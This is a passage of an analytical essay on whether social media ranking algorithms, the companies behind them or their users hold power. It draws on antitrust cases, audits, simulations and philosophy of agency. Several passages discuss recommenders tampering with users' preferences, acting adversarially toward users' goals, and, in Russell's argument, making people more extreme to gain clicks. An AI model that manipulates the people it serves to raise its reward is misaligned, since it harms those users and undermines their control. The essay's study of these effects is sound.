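Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026) reports that she ruled X had not shown the kind of harm antitrust law covers, even if it had lost revenue or had to cut its prices. She wrote that if GARM did stand between X and its customers, that was equivalent to "the advertiser-customers themselves deciding not to deal".

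*X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (Sriram, 2026) reports that X and the federation settled in July and that the federation promised not to revive GARM or create anything similar. X is still appealing against ten advertisers, and MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department supports the appeal. The American Antitrust Institute, which has taken neither side, thinks the judge conflated two questions. It argues that sales lost to a boycott by powerful buyers can be the kind of harm antitrust law recognizes, and that whether this boycott actually reduced competition is a separate question.

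### The FTC's terms for ad agencies

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also acted against coordination by restricting an agency that buys ads for advertisers. In September 2025 it approved final terms for the agency, Omnicom, to buy its rival Interpublic for $13.5 billion (FTC, 2025). The terms bar Omnicom from withholding advertising from a publisher because of the publisher's political or ideological viewpoint, unless an individual client expressly tells it to.

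In April 2026 the FTC accused three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding since 2018 on common "brand safety" standards that cut off advertising money to sites they associated with misinformation. They settled on similar terms, and Havas, the last of the six biggest agencies, followed. No trial has tested the accusations. Elise Phillips of the advocacy group Public Knowledge objected to the Omnicom order because, in her view, it involves the government in deciding which outlets get advertising money (MediaPost, *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions*, 2025).

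Under these orders an advertiser can still decide for itself where its ads appear, but a platform can easily absorb the loss of one advertiser. The orders also do not affect the case of the angry posts, which does not depend on any agreement. Thousands of advertisers who have never spoken to each other can each bid a little less to appear beside insults, and a platform whose average price falls by 8% has the same reason to demote the posts.

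## Is it the joint result of users and the algorithm?

Users and creators may shape a feed without agreeing to. They can make it angrier, for example, even if none of them decided that it should be. Someone replies to a post because it annoys her. Retraining on her reply shifts the model's parameters slightly, so other people see more posts like that one, and a creator who notices writes another.

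On this view, the power is nobody's in particular, and asking whose it is resembles asking which driver caused a traffic jam. Each driver braked for a reason, none of them wanted the jam, and it would probably have formed with other drivers on the road. The company also reacts to others, since it adjusts the algorithm's weights in response to what users did last month.

### How the loop runs

Take post B, the angry post from the toy case. When people reply to it, retraining raises the predicted chance of a reply to similar posts, so the ranker places them higher. More people see them, and some of those people reply, which adds to the next log. Others follow the author, and in the X experiment new follows changed even people's chronological feeds. Meanwhile few people see the posts that ranked low, so the log contains little about how anyone would have reacted to them. (A ranker might also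 learn to change users' preferences because changed users yield more reward, which is called user tampering, but the loop works without it.)

Creators also respond to the algorithm. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) describes engagement ranking as a selection environment. Creators try different kinds of post, the ranker gives some of them a larger audience, and creators then make more of whatever reached people. A style of posting can spread this way without anyone designing it.

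Clementson thinks this explains how ranking can seriously damage the supply of information even though experiments disagree about whether feeds persuade people in the short term. In an invented example of how this could happen, angry posts start as 20% of what creators write, and the ranker gives each one twice as many views as a calm post. Every month, creators match their mix of posts to the previous month's views.

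| Month | Angry share of posts written | Angry share of views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 67% | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 89% |

The ranker, its weights and the users' tastes stay the same throughout. If researchers move some volunteers in month 5 to a feed that treats all posts alike, those volunteers see 80% angry posts instead of 89%. The researchers will report that ranking raises the share of angry posts by 9 percentage points. But if the feed had treated all posts alike from the start, the share would have stayed at 20%.

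The example exaggerates, since real creators don't follow views this closely and many people post for their friends. Clementson's article is also a commentary, and ranking's effect on what people write is much harder to measure than its effect on what they see. The case of the Polish party that turned its posts negative after Facebook's 2018 change suggests that ranking affects what people write, but the figures were the party's own team's estimate.

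In *Ranking for engagement*, the economists Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio build a formal model of a similar loop, in which users' behaviour determines which items the ranking makes visible, and visibility in turn affects behaviour. They find that misinformation spreads further when the platform boosts items that people like or reshare. The company therefore influences the loop's outcome, because it sets how much a reshare counts in the ranking.

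Companies also respond to creators. X, for example, labels posts that fish for replies. According to Mick, it has also written a rule, still switched off, that would impose a 70% cut on strangers' posts that get more than seven reposts per hundred likes. If X turns the rule on, creators who rely on reposts will presumably look for another tactic that works.

### Bots that followed YouTube's recommendations

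If users' own tastes drive what they watch, someone who blindly accepts recommendations should end up with milder videos than someone who chooses. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using the viewing histories of real Americans. They picked 125 histories from a panel of 87,988 people whose desktop browsing a research company had recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these, 93 came from people who watched a lot of far-right news, a group that made up only about 1% of the histories in the larger sample.

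For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One chose the top "up next" video, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage.

The bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the real person. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage, especially for bots with longer histories. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's viewing mostly reflected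 their own preferences and that the recommender, if anything, moderated it.

This is good evidence against the popular story that YouTube's recommendations gradually draw unsuspecting viewers towards extremism. It is weaker evidence about where viewers' tastes came from. The study measures a person's preference by scoring how partisan the videos they watched were, then subtracting the score for a bot that copied their history and followed recommendations. But the person was already using YouTube, so earlier recommendations may have helped form that preference, and copying their history doesn't show whether they did.

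The researchers also limit their conclusion to the period after 2019, when YouTube substantially changed its algorithm. If those changes made the recommendations moderate, then the company decided how the loop would treat far-right viewers. The study can't test this because it has no bots from before 2019.

### A social network of 500 language models

We can also find out what ranking contributes by removing it and seeing what remains. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, did this in a simulation of 500 invented users that ran for 10,000 steps. They took each user's age, party, income and interests from an American election survey, then used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to choose what each user would post and repost and whom they would follow.

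The users sorted themselves by party. The network averaged −0.84 on an index where −1 means people follow only their own side and 0 means they follow both sides equally. The top 10% of users had 75–80% of the followers, and 10% of the posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan users also attracted slightly more followers (correlation 0.11).

Larooij and Törnberg go too far in saying that these patterns arose without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization. Each simulated user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers. The simulation favoured strangers' posts with many reposts, which is a simple kind of engagement ranking.

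The better test is therefore one of the six remedies they tried, which showed the strangers' posts newest first. The remedies were more drastic than a commercial platform would be likely to adopt.

| Change to the simulated platform | Result |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' newest posts, not their most popular | Much more equal attention, no less sorting by party, more influence for partisan users |
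| Favour posts with few reposts | Somewhat more equal attention, little else |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little change |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Slightly less sorting by party (−0.74), weaker advantage for partisan users, more unequal attention |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change in the network, although users followed and reposted more |
| Hide users' biographies | Little change |

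When the feed showed the newest posts first, the most popular user had an average of 56 followers instead of 203. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 if everyone has the same number and close to 1 if one person has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. In this simulation, popularity ranking caused much of the inequality in attention, but the sorting by party did not depend on it.

Real people might behave differently. A language model that plays a Republican may follow other Republicans because it learned a stereotype of how Republicans act. Two other models produced the same broad patterns, but they were probably trained on similar text. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge the risk of such biases and present their results as a starting point. The simulation still gives some support to the idea that people can divide themselves by party even without a feed ranked by engagement.

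### Can one person steer TikTok?

If behaviour produces the feed, each user should at least be able to steer their own. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well users can do this on TikTok. They found a way to copy one account's viewing history to new accounts, so that accounts with the same past could then behave differently.

In one test, all the copied accounts had a history of watching cooking videos. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that marked it "Not Interested". The last share was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no interest in cooking. The button evidently works, but users have to find it in TikTok's share menu or by long-pressing the video.

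The effect often wore off when an account changed its behaviour. In a longer experiment, run five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting, some accounts skipped a topic for 200 videos and then started watching it again. The topic came back in all five cooking runs, four of the fitness runs and two of the betting runs. It came back less often for accounts that had used "Not Interested". A feed should work this way for someone who had merely tired of recipes, but it is less welcome to someone who is trying to give up gambling and watches one betting video in a weak moment.

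A person's behaviour doesn't fully determine what TikTok shows them either. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 fake accounts that all followed the same rule. Each watched, liked and bookmarked videos that matched its assigned topics and opinions, and skipped the rest. TikTok reinforced an interest in US politics but moved accounts interested in vaccines or climate change towards neutral videos. Since the accounts behaved alike, something other than their behaviour must explain the difference. Other users may react differently to those topics, creators may make fewer videos about them, or TikTok may treat them specially because of misinformation. The audit can't separate these explanations, and only the last would be a decision by TikTok.

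### Replies to posts people dislike

A user can also influence a feed without getting what they want from it. In the study that Stanford HAI describes, X's For You feed favoured posts that clashed with users' values. In an article carried by Stuff, the researchers explain that people mostly follow accounts and like posts that match their values, but they often reply to posts that don't, and replies count for more than likes. Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions in the study, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

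The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, apparently because Democrats disagreed more with the posts they replied to. The study observed people's feeds in September and October 2024 without changing them, so it can't prove that the replies caused the mismatch. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an earlier experiment whose results are consistent with the study's, found that Twitter's ranking amplified hostile posts about political opponents, and users said these posts made them feel worse.

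These findings bear on the view that the joint result is the users' own power. A woman who replies to an insult and then gets more insults is in much the same position as Abizadeh's robbed almsgiver. On any account that requires a holder of power to favour the outcome, her replies make her a cause of the further insults but not a holder of power.

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that Americans overall prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users of social media prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. These heavy users also supply a disproportionate share of the behaviour that trains the ranker. So the feed may suit the users who do most to shape it, even if they never meant to influence what others see.

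### Push and pull

In *Push and Pull*, Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024) propose a way to measure how much control people have over their own attention and each other's. Pull measures how well a platform serves someone who wants to see certain things. Push measures how well it serves someone who wants others to see certain things, such as an advertiser or an influencer. On a social feed, the same person may want both at different times.

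Both measures start from the total value of a feed to one person:

U = Σ δₙ × u(item in place n)

Here u is how much the person values an item, and δₙ is how much attention the nth place gets. Pull is the value the user gets from the actual feed, as a fraction of the most the platform could deliver given what it knows about the user's preferences. Push is the same fraction for the influencer.

Suppose a feed has two places, and the second gets half as much attention as the first. A user values her friend's post at 10 and an influencer's video at 4. The influencer cares only about his own video, which is worth 6 to him if she gives it her full attention. (The numbers are invented.)

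| Order | Value to the user | Pull | Value to the influencer | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend first | 10 + 2 = 12 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Influencer first | 4 + 5 = 9 | 0.75 | 6 | 1 |

The platform chooses the order of the feed, so it decides how to divide control between the user and the influencer. If the user had liked the influencer's video best, the same order would have served them both.

This measure has a serious problem when applied to an engagement-ranked feed, because platforms infer u from behaviour. If a user keeps replying to insults, the platform may conclude that she values insults highly. A feed full of insults would then give her a pull close to 1 while making her miserable. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that what people attend to can differ sharply from what is good for them, as with addictive or divisive content.

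One remedy is to ask people what they value. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), researchers gave users controls for setting how much weight their feeds gave to each of a range of basic human values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that reflected their values and differed substantially from the engagement-ranked ones. But they could do so only because someone had built the controls. X could offer the same controls to everyone, but no user can make it do so.

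### What users can do together and the company can do alone

In the toy case, users could reverse the order of the two posts without any new controls. With the reply weight at 10, post B scored 0.35 and post A, the news report, scored 0.20. If the chance of a reply to B fell from 0.03 to 0.005, B would score 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 and rank below A.

Five out of every six people who now reply to posts like B would have to stop to produce that fall. If slightly more than half stopped, A would be narrowly ahead. The company can get the same order by lowering the reply weight from 10 to anything below 2.5, even if everyone keeps replying as before.

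One user can change her own feed to some extent, as the TikTok accounts did by skipping cooking videos, but she can't take post B out of anyone else's feed. If she stops replying, she loses the satisfaction of answering back, and the prediction for other people hardly changes. Millions of users might all want the news report to rank above the angry post and still keep replying to that post, because each would give up that satisfaction for no visible result.

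In Morriss's terms, X's users have the ability to change the feed but not the ableness, because they have no way to coordinate acting all at once and no procedure for deciding what they want as a group. A campaign could provide some of this coordination, as Stop Hate for Profit did for advertisers, but it would need to organise far more people.

In July 2026, X showed how much easier the change is to make from inside. Nikita Bier, then its head of product, announced what he called a small tweak that would show people more posts from accounts they followed that also followed them. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) quotes him explaining that the algorithm had been missing this data, which had made the replies feel like a battleground between strangers. *Twitter Thoughts For You* reports that, in one user's count of the first 300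 items in his feed, the share from accounts he followed rose from 27% before the change to 37% after it.

Bier later told his followers that X had multiplied the reply predictor by 15 for friends' posts, and that this had reduced ragebait, meaning posts that provoke people into angry replies, by an order of magnitude. He published no data, and a single user's count is weak evidence. But if he was even roughly right, a few employees achieved in weeks what millions of annoyed users had not. They also seem to have got the result they wanted, which Facebook did not in 2018.

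This doesn't settle the matter completely, because ragebait may return in another form once creators work out what the new formula rewards. But the contrast does show that users and the company are not equal partners. Both shape what the feed shows, but only the company can change the formula, so it would be misleading to say that they chose the result together.

### Feeds, languages and markets

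Someone who follows Hayward or Foucault in looking for power without a holder could accept all this and still be unconvinced. X and Facebook have been able to stop ranking by engagement for years, but they haven't done so. If almost anyone running these companies would make nearly the same choices, the ability to choose differently explains very little. The structure of the business, including its users' habits, would explain more.

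Lazar replies that an identifiable party can change a ranking system at will, unlike a language or a market. Nobody can change what an English word means by tomorrow, and no single trader sets the price in a large market. He also stresses that such software monitors the relationships it mediates and can intervene in them as they happen. A language has no operator and no mechanism for doing this.

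Suppose one authority controls every traffic light in the city and has a record of every car. Even if nobody planned the traffic jam, it makes sense to ask the authority why it left the lights as they were. Blaming the drivers would be a poor answer, although each of them did brake.

Lazar's reply is strongest for the order of the posts, which the company can change at will, and weaker for what the loop has already produced. In the earlier example, angry posts had grown from 20% to 80% of what creators wrote by month 5. If the company then made the ranker treat all posts alike, angry posts would still get 80% of views, so creators who match their output to last month's views would keep writing 80% angry posts. To get back to 20%, the company would have to give each angry post half as many views as each calm one for four months.

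A real platform would not follow this arithmetic, but studies have found similar patterns that outlast the ranking. On X, people who switch the algorithm off keep following the accounts they followed while it was on. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, removing popularity ranking spread attention more evenly but left people following their own side. A company can arrange for its users to see fewer angry posts next week. Getting Republicans and Democrats to follow each other depends on millions of people whom the company can influence but not command, so the structural account fits that case better.

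## Can an optimizer that is unaware of its influence have power?

X's employees can change the formula, but they don't choose which post a particular person sees first. The ranker does, and it doesn't represent that person as someone with opinions. If an editor chose what millions of people read, we would say the editor had power over them. Philosophers disagree about what software would have to be like to have such power.

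### Lazar's two tests

Lazar allows that software sometimes exercises power itself, and he gives a test for this in each of two essays. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar holds that A very likely has power over B if three conditions are met:

- A can substantially affect B.
- A has the ability to do otherwise.
- A is not under the effective control of some other agent.

He offers this only "roughly speaking". If a system just follows rules people wrote, he thinks it may be only a tool, and the people who put it in place hold the power. If it learned its own rules and works at a speed and scale its makers can't effectively control, perhaps it has power itself.

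The second test comes from *Governing the Algorithmic City*, where Lazar says that an AI system itself exercises power when it makes decisions that materially affect people's prospects, options and attitudes in ways "not antecedently foreseeable and controllable" by those who design or deploy it. This could mean that the effects must be both unforeseeable and uncontrollable, or that either one is enough. He then explains that the designers or deployers do not substantially control the decisions, which suggests that control matters more to him than foresight.

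In Lazar's view, a system can exercise power without being conscious or morally responsible. It can also exercise power of its own while serving as a company's tool. His example is the chatbot Claude, which Anthropic trained on a list of principles that overlapped and sometimes conflicted. The principles had no order of priority, so the model itself did much of the interpreting. When Claude refuses a request, Lazar thinks that both Anthropic and the model exercise power over the user.

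### How a ranker does on the tests

A ranker can substantially affect people, at least if we count small effects on very many of them, as Lazar does. In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on changed some people's political priorities within weeks.

It is harder to say whether a ranker could do otherwise. It would have put the news report above the angry post if the user's history had been different, but a thermostat can do otherwise in that sense too. Given the same history, posts and weights, the ranker can't rank the posts differently. That may be an unfair test, since philosophers dispute whether people could ever act differently in exactly the same circumstances. But an editor who learns that a story is cruel can hold it back for that reason, whereas the ranker can respond only to what affects the score.

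Effective control is the ability to foresee what a system will do and to change it. X has more of this control over some effects than over others.

| Effect of the ranker | Can X foresee it? | Can X control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Where a post appears in one person's feed | Only by running the ranker | Yes |
| How many replies people write | Roughly, after a trial on some users | Largely, by changing the weights |
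| Which political issues people care about | Hardly | It can change the ranking but can't reliably choose the result |

On the looser reading of the second test, the ranker exercises power over both the position of each post and people's politics, but on the stricter reading, only over their politics. It fails on both readings for replies, which are among the few things X built it to produce. This result is strange if power involves getting one's way, because the ranker passes most clearly for people's politics, an outcome that its training doesn't reward and nobody chose.

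### The visa lottery

Suppose a government has 1,000 visas for 50,000 applicants, and a sealed machine picks the winners using random noise from an electronic circuit. The draw changes people's lives more than a feed usually does. The machine could have picked other names, and nobody can foresee or influence the result. The machine seems to meet every condition in both tests, yet few people would say that it has power over the applicants. Most would say that the government has power over them, or that the outcome was luck.

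Lazar could reply that the government has effective control, since it can switch the machine off or hand out visas some other way. But X can switch off its ranker too, so by the same reasoning the ranker would have no power either.

A better reply is that the machine doesn't make decisions. Lazar says in a footnote that a merely "functional agent" is enough for his purposes if it can represent its environment and act within it to achieve goals. The visa machine represents nothing and has no goals. This explains why it lacks power, but it also means that unpredictability alone never gives a system power, so a ranker must have something else that the machine lacks.

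### Does a ranker have goals?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we may say that a system has goals when this helps us predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance. For example, someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to capture their queen, even though they know it is only running code.

One can take this stance towards very simple things. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett discusses a thermostat that closes a switch because it "wants" the room to be at 65 degrees and "thinks" that closing the switch will achieve this. He adds what he calls a unity condition. An animal looks for food in many different ways, prompted by different sights and smells. Saying that it wants food shows what these have in common, which its physiology is unlikely to show. A thermostat does much the same thing every time, and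 a short account of its mechanism covers everything it does.

A ranker comes somewhere between the two. Its last step is a short sum, so we can explain why one score beats another without saying that the ranker wants anything. But if it shows one person football and another insults, we would learn little about why by tracing the numbers inside the network. It is more useful to say that the ranker shows people whatever they are likely to react to.

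MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it picks at random. For a single choice, the measure is:

G = average of log q − log(1/n)

Here n is the number of options, and q is the probability that a goal-seeking model assigns to the option the system took. The measure sets the model's competence at whatever level best fits the system's behaviour. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, G is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores zero.

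The same calculation works for visa draws between one engineer and one other applicant, and for a ranker that has to order two posts. (Apart from the mouse, the figures are invented.)

| System | Supposed goal | How often its choice serves the goal | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair visa machine | Admit engineers | 50% | 0 |
| Loaded visa machine | Admit engineers | 80% | 0.19 |
| Mouse | Reach the cheese | 80% | 0.19 |
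| Ranker | Put the more engaging post first | 90% | 0.37 |
| Same ranker | Put the conservative post first | 55% | 0.005 |

The measure distinguishes the ranker from the fair lottery, and shows that engagement explains the ranker's behaviour far better than politics does. But if officials weight the lottery machine so that engineers are four times as likely as anyone else to be chosen, it scores as highly as the mouse. The weighting surely gives the machine no power over the applicants, because the goal that its behaviour fits belongs to the officials.

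*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) treats goals in Dennett's sense as the minimum for being an agent and adds four other dimensions on which agents can differ: autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. A ranker has little autonomy because it acts only when somebody opens the app, although it does learn from data. It has more efficacy, the ability to affect the world without someone else's help, since no employee has to approve the feed. Its planning depends on how engineers train it, and it entirely lacks intentionality, which is acting for reasons that one can reflect on.

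Dung's example of a robot that moves at random is close to the fair visa machine. The robot starts its own movements and affects its surroundings, but it isn't an agent because it has no goals. None of Dung's five dimensions of agency requires consciousness by definition, so being unaware doesn't by itself rule out a ranker as an agent. But his account describes degrees and kinds of agency, and doesn't settle how much agency something needs to hold power.

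### If the consequences changed

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent more sharply, as something that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A mouse that usually finds cheese on the right will learn to go left if someone starts putting the cheese there.

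The loaded visa machine fails this test. If engineers stopped taking up their visas, it would keep favouring them until officials changed the odds. A thermostat fails too, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and its creation process together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

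They make the same distinction for systems that learn by trial and error. The training process together with the policy it produces counts as an agent, but the finished policy usually doesn't, because it no longer adapts. Suppose people stop replying to angry posts. X's ranker will change some of its scores immediately, because it reads each user's recent history, but it will still turn histories into predictions in the same way. Only retraining changes how it does that, so the optimizer, which includes the training process, is a better candidate for an agent than the ranker.

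*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system has agency depends on the frame of reference one chooses. This seems right about rankers, but we still have to decide how much to count as part of the system. If we include the people who choose the ranker's weights, we are asking about the company instead of the optimizer.

Kenton and colleagues test whether an agent pursues an outcome for its own sake by breaking the link between the outcome and whatever normally follows from it, then checking whether the agent still adapts its behaviour to bring the outcome about. By this test, the optimizer pursues replies for their own sake, while X pursues them for the money they bring. If replies no longer earned X any money, the optimizer would still learn which posts get replies and the ranker would still promote them, but X would presumably lower the weight on replies.

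### The next click and the long run

Some optimizers don't take account of later consequences. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares two methods of training. In supervised learning, training compares the system's answers with the correct ones and treats each example separately. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a reward and enters a new situation that depends partly on its action, and training favours actions that lead to more reward in total. Butlin thinks reinforcement learning, unlike supervised learning, produces agents in a minimal sense, because it teaches a system to do things for the sake of what they make possible later.

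Suppose a video app can show someone either a prank or the first lesson of a chess course. One ranker predicts only how long the person will watch the current video. Another has learned from long-run reward and weights each minute spent watching the next video as, say, 0.9 of a minute spent watching the current one.

| Video | Minutes watched now | Expected minutes of next video | Score from the first ranker | Score from the second ranker |
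|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 6.6 |
| Chess lesson | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 |

The first ranker shows the prank and the second shows the lesson. Nobody has to tell the second ranker that a first lesson leads to others. One common training method corrects its estimates by this amount:

error = R + γQ′ − Q

R is the reward just received, γ is the discount of 0.9, Q′ is the estimated value of the best next step, and Q is the old estimate for the step just taken. If the ranker's estimate for the chess lesson had been only 2, the error would be 2 + 9 − 2 = 9, and training would raise the estimate by a fraction of that. Over many rounds, the estimates for earlier videos come to reflect the rewards from the later videos they led to.

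X's published ranker is much closer to the first kind, because it is trained by comparing its predictions with what users did. Its outputs affect its later inputs, since people can reply only to posts they have seen, but Butlin argues that such effects don't matter if the learning method ignores sequences. According to the August figures, X gives a predicted follow eight times the weight of a like, presumably because the people who set the weight, rather than the ranker, anticipated that following someone would bring a user back.

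Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, similarly note that people don't usually call image-recognition systems agents, because these systems only predict and categorise. X's prediction model, considered separately, fits this description. But X's code acts on the predictions immediately and without anyone's approval, so the complete ranker does more than predict.

A ranker that only predicts clicks can still depend on how posts change people. Kenton and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal to reward a recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, to keep it from manipulating users. If engineers fit that model to past behaviour, it will reflect how the posts affected people. Suppose angry headlines put readers in a mood to click. The records contain the clicks but not the mood, and the model will learn to predict more clicks on angry headlines.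 If the headlines stopped having this effect, retraining would lower those predictions. Kenton and colleagues say one can interpret such a system as influencing people in a goal-directed way, although it may not represent moods at all.

The two kinds of ranker therefore differ less sharply than Butlin's examples suggest. They still differ, because the first ranker will never give up a minute now to gain several later.

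Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* assesses a recommender trained to maximise the time people spend watching videos over a series of recommendations. Crook rates it high on goal-directedness, low to moderate on autonomy and very low on the ability to reflect on its goals. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) set a higher bar for agency. They deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because such systems work within rigid objectives that people programmed. This is true of Crook's recommender, which can't question whether watch time is worth increasing, even though it can learn that certain videos, such as chess lessons, increase it.

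### What a ranker could favour

Abizadeh reserves agent power for intentional agents, and his welcome test requires that the agent favour the outcome. The best case for a ranker passing this test concerns engagement. An optimizer trained on watch time increases it across very different people and videos, and adjusts when people's tastes change. If Dennett's kind of wanting is enough, the optimizer wants watch time and gets it. It might also pass the version of the test that applies before the event, since it would produce more shares if shares were its objective.

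But somebody else would have to give it that objective. Imagine that Abizadeh's mafia godfather has a lieutenant whose wishes he can rewrite, and that the gang does whatever the lieutenant wants. The lieutenant seems to have power, but whenever the two men disagree, the godfather can get his own way by rewriting the lieutenant's wishes. X's ranker is in a similar position. If X wanted fewer replies, somebody would make the weight on replies negative, and the ranker would demote posts likely to draw replies as reliably as it had promoted them. It could not change its objective on its own or prevent somebody else from changing it.

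People don't choose all their desires either, and a woman who wants a car because of an advertisement still has the power to buy it. But the advertiser can't reset her wishes at will, as a platform can reset its ranker's objective, and she can weigh this wish against others, such as saving for a house. The ranker's objective includes several reactions, but the ranker can't question the weights assigned to them.

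The case is much weaker for political opinions. Abizadeh does allow that agents can exercise power over by-products they never intended. He describes a film mogul who coerces women into sex, which leads women on his sets to defer to his artistic judgement out of fear. The mogul didn't intend this deference, but he favours it, and a general wish to subordinate women explains both the coercion and why he welcomes the deference. His imprisonment is also a by-product, but because he doesn't favour it, he caused it without exercising power over it.

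A ranker that optimizes for replies has no wider preference of this kind linking that goal to a shift in people's politics. If users had reacted more to liberal posts, the same ranker with the same weights would presumably have shown more of them. Kenton and colleagues' method also applies here. If people's opinions didn't affect how they reacted to posts, a change in those opinions wouldn't affect the ranker's training. So opinions are, at most, a means to engagement for the optimizer.

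This is also where being unaware makes the most difference. The ranker has no representation of itself, so unlike Abizadeh's business "disrupters", it can't favour its own role in whatever happens.

So a ranker has a great deal of entity power but no agent power over people's opinions. The case for agent power over engagement is weak for a ranker like X's and stronger for an optimizer trained on long-run reward, if one accepts Dennett's undemanding idea of wanting. Even then, the optimizer would have this power only as long as the company left its objective unchanged.

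Entity power can still be a serious matter. Nobody thinks a drug has to want something before we test it for side effects.

### Does power need a mind?

Perhaps this gives too much weight to what goes on inside the system. A musician whose audience disappears after X retrains its model loses as much as she would if a hostile editor had dropped her. Lazar finds it natural to speak of power when an automated system does something that would be an exercise of power if a person did it. We also say that companies have power, although few people think a company has experiences. If a company can have power because of its goals, its information and the way it acts on them, it seems arbitrary to deny that an optimizer can have power because it has no experiences.

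Crook adds a practical reason to think of recommenders as agents. People recognise agents by signs such as a body that moves by itself, and they respond with caution, as when a runner slows down near a growling dog. A recommender shows few such signs, so people may not be on their guard against it, even though it learns and adapts in pursuit of its goal. Crook calls a system adversarial towards a user if it behaves as if it were maximising something that depends on her acting against her own considered goals. The system doesn't have to intend this or know what her goals are. If she has decided to be asleep by eleven, an app that gains from every extra minute of viewing may fit the definition.

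This is a good reason to be careful with a feed, but it doesn't show that the feed has power, since an icy road also calls for care. The comparison with companies is a better argument for attributing power, though it overlooks an important difference. An optimizer trained on viewing time can't decide that its users' sleep matters more, however much it learns about them, whereas a company's board can.

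Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), object to searching for agency inside a model. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that people attribute agency to one another in particular social settings, and that agency is tied to who is accountable for what. They would rather study when people start treating a system as an agent than measure how much agency it has. They add that companies may benefit from persuading the public that their models are agents, because this can shift blame from the company to an opaque network.

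They are right that how people talk about a system can change whom they blame, but the systems themselves can still differ. A ranker trained on long-run reward will show the chess lesson where the other ranker shows the prank, whatever anyone calls them. Timaite and Castelle could answer that society still has to decide whether this difference is enough to make something an agent. That seems fair, and it applies to the visa machine as well, since we can't determine by measurement what "power" should mean.

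Lazar's view that software can be both a tool and a holder of power answers their worry about blame more directly, because attributing power to a ranker then need not take any away from the company. We expect owners to keep their dogs on a lead, even though a dog has far more of a will than a ranker does. If anything, a company that releases a system whose effects it can't foresee has more to explain.

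## Can an unaware optimizer accumulate power?

Power accumulates when influence grows, lasts and gives its holder something to put to further use. A ranker that has only entity power could still become more influential every year, but that alone wouldn't mean it was accumulating power. A busker's crowds may get bigger each week, but she loses each one by the next day. If she collects email addresses, she can fill a hall next month and later ask the same people to buy a record or sign a petition.

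### Russell's claim about clicks

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that feeds already gain influence over their users without anyone intending it. An algorithm that maximizes clicks can show people what they like, but Russell thinks it can get more clicks by changing people so that they become easier to predict. In his view, people with more extreme political opinions are more predictable, so the algorithm learns to make its users more extreme. Each change would make later recommendations more likely to be clicked.

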